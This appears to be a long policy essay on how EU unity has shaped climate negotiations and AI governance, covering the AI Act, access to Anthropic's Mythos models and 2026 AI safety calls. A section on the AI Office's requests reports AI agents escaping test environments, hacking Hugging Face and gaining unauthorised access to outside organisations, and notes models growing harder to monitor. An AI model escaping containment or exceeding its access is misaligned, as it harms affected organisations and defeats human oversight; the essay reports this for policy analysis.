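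Other governments objected mainly to the EU's demand that their airlines pay Europe for emissions over other countries and the open sea, and partly to the EU legislating before it had their agreement. The EU was just as united after November 2012 as before, yet the threats faded once it limited the charge to flights within Europe. This is fairly strong evidence that they were not objecting to the EU's unity.

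Unity did matter in a less direct way. Charging for long-distance flights was practical only for a bloc, because a single European country that tried it would have lost traffic to airports in neighbouring countries. Neither Germany nor France could exempt Chinese airlines from the common law to rescue Airbus orders, so when the pressure on individual governments worked, the whole EU retreated.

### The carbon border charge

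The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from producing them, at the price that EU producers pay for allowances. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose producing a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European price is €80 per tonne. When the charge applies in full, in 2034, the importer will owe €160. If the country of origin had already charged €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer would owe €100.

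The EU's carbon border charge is meant to stop factories from moving to countries where they can emit for free. Importers started reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge began to apply to goods imported from January 2026. India, China, Russia and others call it protectionism. They also argue that it imposes European climate policy on poorer countries, although the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own targets. Russia began a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. Countries now regularly dispute the charge at UN climate conferences too. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries listed it among their grievances at the closing session in Antalya in November 2026.

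These objections don't depend on the EU being a bloc. Britain, now outside the EU, plans a similar charge from January 2027, and India raised the same complaint in its trade talks with Britain. How the EU treats its partners has probably mattered too. In its August 2025 trade statement with the United States, the EU promised "additional flexibilities" in applying its own charge, which is unlikely to have reassured poorer exporters that it applies the rules evenly.

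Resistance to the EU's carbon border charge is also a poor measure of its failure. Several exporting countries, including Turkey, have been building their own carbon markets, partly because they keep the revenue from a carbon price paid at home. So the charge is changing policy in some of the countries that object to it. But it erodes goodwill that the EU needs in the climate talks, where nothing can be decided without those countries' consent.

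### The shipping vote of October 2025

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Ships would have to reduce their emissions per unit of energy, and those that missed the limits would pay $100 to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide (Pacheco, 2026, *Brussels instructs EU countries to be tough on net-zero shipping goals*). The money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and fuels. Formal adoption, due in October, required a two-thirds majority.

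The EU is not a member of the IMO, so its 27 governments had to vote individually. On 10 October, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2093* (2025) committed them to support adoption of the framework, "acting jointly in the interest of the Union". The same day, three US cabinet members called the framework a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations" and threatened any country that voted for it. TerraDaily lists visa restrictions, bans on ships entering American ports, commercial penalties and possible sanctions on officials. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) also lists tariffs and port fees.

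When governments met in London the following week, Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. Its delegate argued that the IMO couldn't adopt the framework as "a divided house" (S&P Global). The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Japan and South Korea abstained (CIMAC, *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*), as did two EU members, Greece and Cyprus.

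This was the first time EU members had broken ranks in an IMO vote, according to Lloyd's List's *‘Furious’ officials consider legal action after Greece and Cyprus break EU unity*. One national official told the publication, "We can do nothing if we are not 27 and stick together." The European Commission considered taking the two countries to court. But the agreed position was to support the framework and didn't mention a motion to delay the decision, so Greece and Cyprus could argue that they had broken no rule. A bloc can evidently split when its mandate doesn't cover the motion being voted on, especially in a forum where an opponent can introduce a new motion at short notice.

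Both countries' shipping companies carry large volumes of American liquefied natural gas, so restrictions at US ports would have been expensive. Cyprus explained its abstention differently, with its shipping ministry telling Politis (*EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*) that a framework adopted by a very narrow margin would be hard to implement and that another year could produce a broader agreement.

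The split did not decide the vote. If Greece and Cyprus had voted with the other members, the motion would still have passed, by 57 to 51. Before the vote, they and Malta had openly threatened to break ranks (The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework*), which may have discouraged wavering governments. But American pressure and China and India changing position probably mattered much more.

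The EU's regional carbon charge on shipping also played a part. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships for their emissions through its own carbon market, including half the emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere. Denmark, which held the Council's presidency at the time of the vote, assessed the defeat for other members in the Council of the European Union's *State of play for the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It reported that several developing countries doubted the EU would give up its regional charge once a global one existed, and it called that uncertainty a key factor in the delay. It recommended a clear signal on the regional charge, more high-level outreach in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and more unity. The point about the regional charge deserves some weight because it is an admission against the EU's own interest, though an American threat is a more obvious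 reason for a government to change its vote within six months.

The US threatened every country that voted in favour, whether or not it belonged to a bloc. Its statement attacked the framework as European, which might suggest that a visible bloc made an easy target, but a small state acting alone would have been even more exposed. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to retaliate when a foreign government uses trade threats to change a member's policy, so unity could in principle have protected Greece and Cyprus, but the EU did not use the law.

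### More unity, and a weaker text

The EU's members did not stay together after the vote. Greece and Saudi Arabia agreed to work on a joint alternative, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Brussels calls for unity as Greece, Saudi Arabia submit proposal*. On 24 April 2026 EU governments agreed to keep pushing for a global carbon price on shipping (Abnett and Saul, *EU prepares to clash with US again over shipping carbon levy*, 2026). They instructed members to "oppose any attempts to remove" the framework, as quoted by Pacheco. This seems to close part of the gap that Greece and Cyprus had used, though a proposal can weaken a framework without removing it. Greece, Italy and Malta were still hesitant, and by September Cyprus had joined them in asking for changes (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus joins Mediterranean four as EU rift deepens over IMO shipping rules*, 2026).

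Nearly 100 delegations spoke at the IMO's spring session, which ended with a plan for two more rounds of talks before a decision in December, according to SWZ Maritime's *IMO MEPC works towards consensus on net zero framework* (2026). When governments met again in London at the end of November 2026, the EU was in the majority. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties, including China, Brazil and the small island states, backed the net zero framework, while the opponents were largely oil producers.

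The majority still didn't get its way. Governments instead approved an outline as the basis for further talks, which makes several changes:

- It replaces the two sets of emission limits with one that splits into two later, without giving a date or the new targets.
- It lets companies meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, instead of paying into the common fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind this idea.
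- It moves the start of the rules from 2027 to 2029 at the earliest.

On 4 December governments put off adopting the Net-Zero Framework for the second time (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). They could technically still adopt the original version, but Schuler thinks this is increasingly unlikely (*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). Shipowners repeated that a global rule must replace regional carbon charges (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026), so the doubt that Denmark identified a year earlier remained.

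This hardly counts as resistance to a united bloc, because the bloc was not fully united and most of the world agreed with its official position. A determined minority objected to the carbon price itself, and the other governments were unwilling to force a vote.

### Belém and the EU's review

The shipping dispute also affected the EU's position for COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil. When EU governments were settling that position, days after the October vote, Greece objected to a paragraph welcoming the shipping measures. The text required unanimity, so the others deleted the paragraph. The members had also argued for most of the year about their own emissions target. Only days before the conference, they agreed on a range, 66.25% to 72.5% below 1990 levels by 2035, rather than a single figure.

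In Belém the EU, small island states and some Latin American countries wanted the final decision to deal with fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia and others blocked this. The United States, which had often helped the EU press for stronger agreements, was absent. *How the EU banished its climate demons* (Weise and Mathiesen, 2025) describes a bloc struggling against the combined weight of China, India, Saudi Arabia and other rising powers. Some EU governments considered walking out, but the EU eventually accepted a deal that promised to triple funding to help poorer countries adapt to climate change and contained no new commitment on fossil fuels.

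In early 2026, an internal EU paper reviewed what had gone wrong. It described a feeling that the EU was "largely isolated in the final phases" and had difficulty turning its ambition into results, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The paper attributed this partly to the EU's failure to use its trade and development policies as leverage. Some governments wanted a clearer rule for when to reject a weak deal.

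This diagnosis heavily emphasizes pressure. Poorer countries had the simpler complaint that the EU resisted an increase in climate funding until late in the talks. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian president of the conference, told Reuters that "ambition" means emissions cuts to the EU, finance to India and technology to other countries. If that is right, the EU was isolated mainly because it asked for what it wanted and was slow to offer what others wanted. A bloc that must settle every financial offer among 27 treasuries may be prone to this, but individual rich countries are not known for making generous offers early either.

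### The collapse at Antalya

A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the EU did reject the deal. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya pact" with no clear language on reducing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries turned it down in the final hours. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late. The presidency said governments still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But many of the decisions were procedural or modest, and governments did not settle a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation funding.

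Accounts of who caused the collapse are almost opposites. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that has long criticised rich countries' climate policies, blame European brinkmanship. They say the EU and a few vulnerable countries told the presidency on the last Saturday evening that they would reject any text without a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. They also say the EU claimed that 130 countries supported this, and that a minister pressed a developing country to agree. In their account, other developing countries replied that the roadmap was a voluntary Brazilian initiative and did not belong in a formal decision, and some complained that the EU was still buying African gas.

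European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) gives the opposite account, in which a small group blocked any language on fossil fuels and a majority refused a text without it. Neither account is neutral, since this one comes from an EU institution and the other relies heavily on unnamed sources.

The counts are also inconsistent. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the roadmap. Only 197 states belong to the climate convention, so if 130 supported it and over 100 did not, more than 30 must appear on both sides. The most likely explanation is that other negotiating groups, like the EU, had trouble speaking for all their members and took positions that some didn't share. Fiji and Panama worked with the EU, for example, and one negotiator warned the presidency not to assume that a whole group agreed with the members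 who had met the presidency alongside the EU.

The rules made a stalemate likely. Consensus in UN climate talks usually means that no country states an objection, which gives each country something close to a veto (Petri and Karlas 2025, *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*). Governments never adopted the draft rule that would have allowed majority votes, because Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed it in the 1990s. As Meunier's model would predict, the EU was better able to block a decision than to win its demands. Its refusal prevented a decision that might have weakened the promise governments made in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but it did not produce a roadmap.

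It is harder to judge whether this was a failure of method. If the Third World Network's account is accurate, the EU repeated its 2010 mistake of consulting a few friendly countries and presenting the rest with a condition. But developing countries also complained that the presidency had not consulted them for two days, which was not the EU's fault. The disagreement over fossil fuels and money predated the Antalya meeting, and better consultation would not have removed it.

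### Would separate governments have met less resistance?

| Dispute | What outsiders mainly objected to | What happened when the EU changed course |
|---|---|---|
| UN speaking rights, 2010–11 | Existence and method | Nearly all opposition disappeared after it accepted limits and consulted everyone |
| Carbon charge on airlines, 2012 | Demands, and the method of legislating first | Threats faded after it limited the charge to flights within Europe |
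| Carbon border charge | Demands | The EU has kept the main design, and exporters still object |
| Shipping framework, 2025–26 | Demands, under heavy US pressure | A weaker text kept the talks going but did not bring adoption |
| Climate talks, 2025–26 | Demands and missing finance, perhaps method | It accepted a weak deal in Belém and refused one in Antalya |

Only the UN case gives much support to the idea that other states resist a bloc because it is a bloc, and in that case the EU was asking for rights as a bloc. Elsewhere, separate governments with the same aims would probably have met similar opposition. India also complained about Britain's border charge, and Britain, like the EU, rejected the Antalya pact.

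A weaker version of the claim still seems right. Unity gives a bloc enough market power to make demands that a single member could not enforce, and some of those demands provoke resistance. The airline charge and the border charge came about this way. The cause of the resistance is power rather than unity, though, and a single large country can provoke the same resentment, as when China and India objected to United States tariffs.

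A common position can also lead outsiders to respond as groups. *Communicative Power Europe*, a study of the UN General Assembly, finds that the EU does badly in open negotiation against a larger group such as the G77, the main coalition of developing countries. It does better when it lobbies that group's members one at a time with new arguments or appeals to shared norms. The EU can do this while keeping its common position, but its diplomats need the time and freedom to discuss that position with each country, and some authority to return with changes to it.

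## What the EU has gained and lost by acting as one on AI

On frontier AI, as on climate, the EU mostly wants others to change what they do. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes Europe's task as regulating AI that it isn't building. Frontier AI is therefore a reformist case, and Meunier's model predicts that unity gives the EU little leverage in such cases, because the developers can carry on as before if talks fail.

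The EU's diplomacy with Washington fits that prediction so far. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*). But the EU has failed to win President Trump over to a global agreement, according to a Financial Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). European officials renewed the attempt in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, hoping that the change in American politics would make an agreement possible.

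The counterargument is that the EU doesn't need anyone's consent to pass a law. If it requires developers to meet safety conditions before they can sell in Europe, those that refuse lose their European customers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in September that companies must prove their services are safe in order to operate in the bloc (The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*).

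This kind of leverage depends heavily on unity. Suppose meeting the rules costs a developer 20, mostly for tests that it runs once, however many customers it has. If the whole European market is worth 100 to the developer, it will comply. A single member state with a twentieth of that market is worth only 5, so the developer would leave rather than meet the same rules there.

But the threat covers only what a company sells in Europe. A developer can delay a model's release there, or use the model internally without selling it. Some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before there was a product to sell.

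### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but it also regulates general-purpose models. Their developers must document how the models work, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models carry extra duties because they may pose "systemic risks", and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must:

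- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties are general, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that turns them into specific steps. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model and report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

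Several American developers signed a European code, which supports the counterargument, but less than it appears to, because many of them had already promised to publish safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities. The code may have made those promises more precise without changing much of what the companies did.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out what it can now do:

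- It can order a developer to open up a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it.
- It can make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators did.
- In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales, so a developer with sales of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion.

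In most of the negotiations described so far, the members had to keep agreeing as the talks went on. Here they agreed once, by qualified majority, and the AI Office can open an investigation without asking 27 governments. A developer can't get an exemption from one friendly government, the way the United States got one from Germany in 1993. This is probably the clearest gain from acting as one on AI.

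The AI Act also concentrates the work in the small AI Office, and there may be no national regulator to notice what the office misses. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). An open letter summarised by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them.

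A single law also lets opponents concentrate their efforts. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the rules for frontier models took effect on time, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

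The first test of these powers came within weeks. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

Both companies gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models can't break out of.

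The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had replied, and the Commission was assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

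The law has gained the EU more information than the companies first volunteered, but whether it has changed how they test their models is much less clear. Press accounts describe the Commission's questions but not the companies' answers. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission also sent both companies legal demands for documents on safety incidents, so even a visible change would be hard to credit to the EU.

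Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as a product put into service. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising Euronews reporting, also quotes an anonymous Commission official, who said the EU wouldn't enforce the law during testing. But the official argued that the law becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

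The comparison is reasonable, but it shows that market access gives the EU power over only a small part of the problem. A virus laboratory has to follow safety rules before anything escapes, but on the official's reading, the EU can act only after an escape, and only if the damage reaches Europe. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so that case probably qualifies, but an agent that broke into a purely American company might not. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the investigation take a broader view, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts accept it, the EU will have much more leverage over developers' internal work.

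The Commission also depends on hearing about incidents. In October it convened its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control. According to Euronews, the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. A government with the developer's offices and staff on its territory has more ways to find out about them, which is one reason the EU still needs the United States.

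### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, on 7 April 2026. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems first. European governments also wanted to test the model, and the EU asked for access, which it did not yet have the power to demand.

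Britain got access first, and its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

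In May, the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic turned down an invitation to a hearing at the European Parliament, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told members of the Parliament that the talks had not yielded access. She said Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, but could only say she hoped it would take the promised precautions if it released Mythos to the public. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cybersecurity model and began contacting member states directly, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

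At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, but ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

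| Model | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Published an evaluation in April | Talks had produced no access by early May |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Had tested it by August | Began testing in September, for defensive use only |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not given it before release | Not given it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | Had access within about a week |

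Britain did better than the EU on three of the four models. This counts against the idea that a bigger bloc gets more, but it isn't good evidence that unity slowed the EU down. Britain's institute had been testing AI models for cyber capabilities since 2023 and worked closely with the country's cybersecurity agency. The EU was still building a secure platform for testing such models, due at the end of 2026 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). A developer would probably have trusted the British institute with a dangerous model first even if Britain had still been an EU member.

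It is also hard to say what the AI Act contributed. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after the AI Office gained the power to demand access, and in May the Commission had warned that it would use that power if needed. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the power existed, and the American order caused part of the delay that followed. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. The prospect of that power may well have encouraged Anthropic to negotiate, but OpenAI's offer in May suggests that competition between developers helped too.

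The weakness of the British approach showed in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, although it reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and copyright, said that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Later that month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit another model.

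The US government was at least part of the obstacle. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and it reversed that decision in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its early access (*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan, 2026).

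On paper, the EU's legal power is more secure than Britain's arrangement, because a developer can't decline. But nobody has tested it against an American ban. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to hand over a model and the US government forbade it, the company would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market. Leaving would cost it a lot of money, but the EU still wouldn't have the model. The June order affected the EU and Britain, which was acting alone, in the same way, and neither seems to have had much say in when it ended.

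Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes and allies leaves the United States no better prepared for a crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence governments would need. Persuading American officials of this will take outreach, and Britain may be better placed than the EU to do it because its testers have results to share.

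### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has also negotiated as one party on an AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including all 27 EU members, and is separate from the EU. From 2022 it hosted talks on a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

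The Commission wanted to negotiate for all EU members because the treaty would overlap with the AI Act, which was then only a draft. It asked the Council of the European Union for a mandate in August 2022 and got one that November. In the meantime, it asked the other participants to postpone the negotiations, so they had to wait for the EU to decide who would represent it.

The mandate's main purpose was to keep the treaty compatible with the AI Act. EU governments and the European Parliament were still arguing about that law, and the Commission didn't want the treaty to settle questions that they had left open. This made the EU a cautious negotiator at first and limited what the Commission could offer, since it could hardly make promises to other countries that the final law might contradict.

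The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and others, wanted it to cover only public authorities unless a country chose to extend it. The Commission wanted it to cover companies too. On this point the EU was the one asking for change, since the AI Act would regulate its companies anyway.

The negotiators settled on a compromise in March 2024. Every party has to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which it has chosen. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security and leaves out national defence altogether.

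This is close to what Meunier's model would predict. The EU protected its own law very well. The European Parliament approved the AI Act the day before negotiators finished the treaty, and a clause in the treaty lets EU members keep applying EU rules among themselves. But the EU did not get the United States to accept the same obligations for companies, and a government can meet the treaty's wording on them with fairly weak measures.

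A firmer EU might have produced a stronger text with fewer signatures. The United States signed in September 2024, on the first day it could, alongside Britain, Norway, Israel and the EU. Whether the concession was justified depends on what the signatures lead to. A country that signs isn't bound until it ratifies, and the Biden administration, which signed for the United States, left office four months later.

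Acting as one also had a less obvious drawback, which is that it made the convention harder to bring into force. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU signed as a single party, so its ratification counts as one of the five, but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. If the 27 governments leave ratification to the EU, those three have to come from countries outside it, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. Three EU countries ratifying separately would have met that condition on their own.

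This is a small version of the problem with pooling votes. It needn't stop the treaty, but allied governments that want an AI agreement to take effect quickly should check how the agreement counts a bloc before they decide to join as one.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The EU's common position on AI does not extend to defence. Member states remain responsible for national security, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army uses a commercial model, the developer still has to meet the rules for the version it sells to everyone else, but the AI Office has no authority over how the army uses it.

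The exclusion covers much of what governments worry about. A model like Mythos can help a hospital find flaws in its network or help an intelligence service break into someone else's. The Commission can ask about the risks of the product on the European market, but it can't negotiate limits on how France or the United States uses such a model in a cyber operation.

The EU has some influence through its budget. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, can't finance lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of target. But member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

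In UN debates, EU members broadly agree that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but they have not always voted alike on what to do about it. In December 2023, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and no EU member opposed it or abstained. A year later, a second resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, including those of Poland and several other eastern EU members.

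The 2023 resolution mainly expressed concern and asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution also set up consultations in New York, alongside the existing talks in Geneva, where any country can block a decision. Russia voted against both resolutions, and countries near it probably have more reason than most to be wary of a process that might limit their weapons but not Russia's.

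Austria, an EU member that wants a binding treaty, led both efforts. If Austria had needed a common EU position first, Poland could have used its veto to delay or weaken the 2024 text. Instead, Austria went ahead with countries from other regions and won a larger majority than the year before.

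## AI coalitions formed in 2026 without a common EU position

Like Austria, Finland and France have gone ahead on AI with partners outside the EU without waiting for a common EU position. In September 2026, Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with Norway, which is not an EU member. Seven weeks later, France brought governments and AI companies together behind a different text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

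The two statements covered similar risks in the same autumn, and five countries signed both, so they are fairly easy to compare. But because neither had a common EU position behind it, the comparison mostly shows what allied governments can do without one, and it can't show whether a united EU would have done better.

### How Norway and Finland gathered signatures

In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about how fast AI was developing. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. By 16 September he was in close contact with colleagues abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

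In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report for The Wall Street Journal that Støre texted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, to ask him to join. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published the two-page call on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' meetings opened in New York. They address its demand for mandatory testing and independent evaluation to companies. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share incident reports and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an international institution.

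The leaders' demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which can't pass laws, so it isn't clear who would make the testing mandatory. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". That fairly describes what they wanted, but the call itself isn't binding.

Another difficulty for the EU countries that signed was that the AI Act already covers frontier models sold in Europe, which leaves a single member little room to add its own testing duty. The Finnish and Dutch leaders were therefore partly calling for something that only the EU could deliver.

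The 22 leaders who had signed at the launch came from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included both Stubb and Finland's prime minister, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

The call stayed open for more leaders to endorse, but it seems to have gained at most one signature in its first week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries on 22 September, but may have reached that number by counting Finland twice. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK on 28 September, counts 22 leaders in one place and 23 in another.

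### Whose position von der Leyen was signing

Only eight of the 27 EU governments had signed the call, though von der Leyen's signature might make it look like an EU position. Those eight countries, with about 38% of the EU's population, fall well short of a qualified majority, and a formal foreign-policy position requires unanimity.

The Commission can't make up for the lack of a common EU position on its own authority. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission needed the Council's approval before signing even a non-binding agreement with Switzerland on the EU's behalf. A public appeal by individual leaders is probably too informal for that rule to apply, but its informality also makes it weak evidence of what the other 19 governments would have accepted.

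France was the most noticeable absence. It was not on the original list, and Stanciuc names it among the countries still missing the next day. The Wall Street Journal's account could suggest that France had signed, because it describes an emerging alliance between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. On 23 September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed "for now" and noted that not signing was different from opposing the call. France may have signed later.

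France also had its own plans. Macron's government had called on the UN Security Council to take up AI, and the Council met on the subject on 23 September. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credited the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. This suggests that France agreed with the general aim but preferred to lead a separate effort.

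### What the Paris Call added

Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers took part, many by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

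Some lists differ here too. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes only six countries, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

The Paris signatories committed to a common evaluation framework that would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also accepted that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role, and committed to improving how they share information about incidents.

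| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring a joint mechanism |
| New international institution | UN members should explore creating one | Not proposed |
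| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments commit to offering safe and confidential channels |
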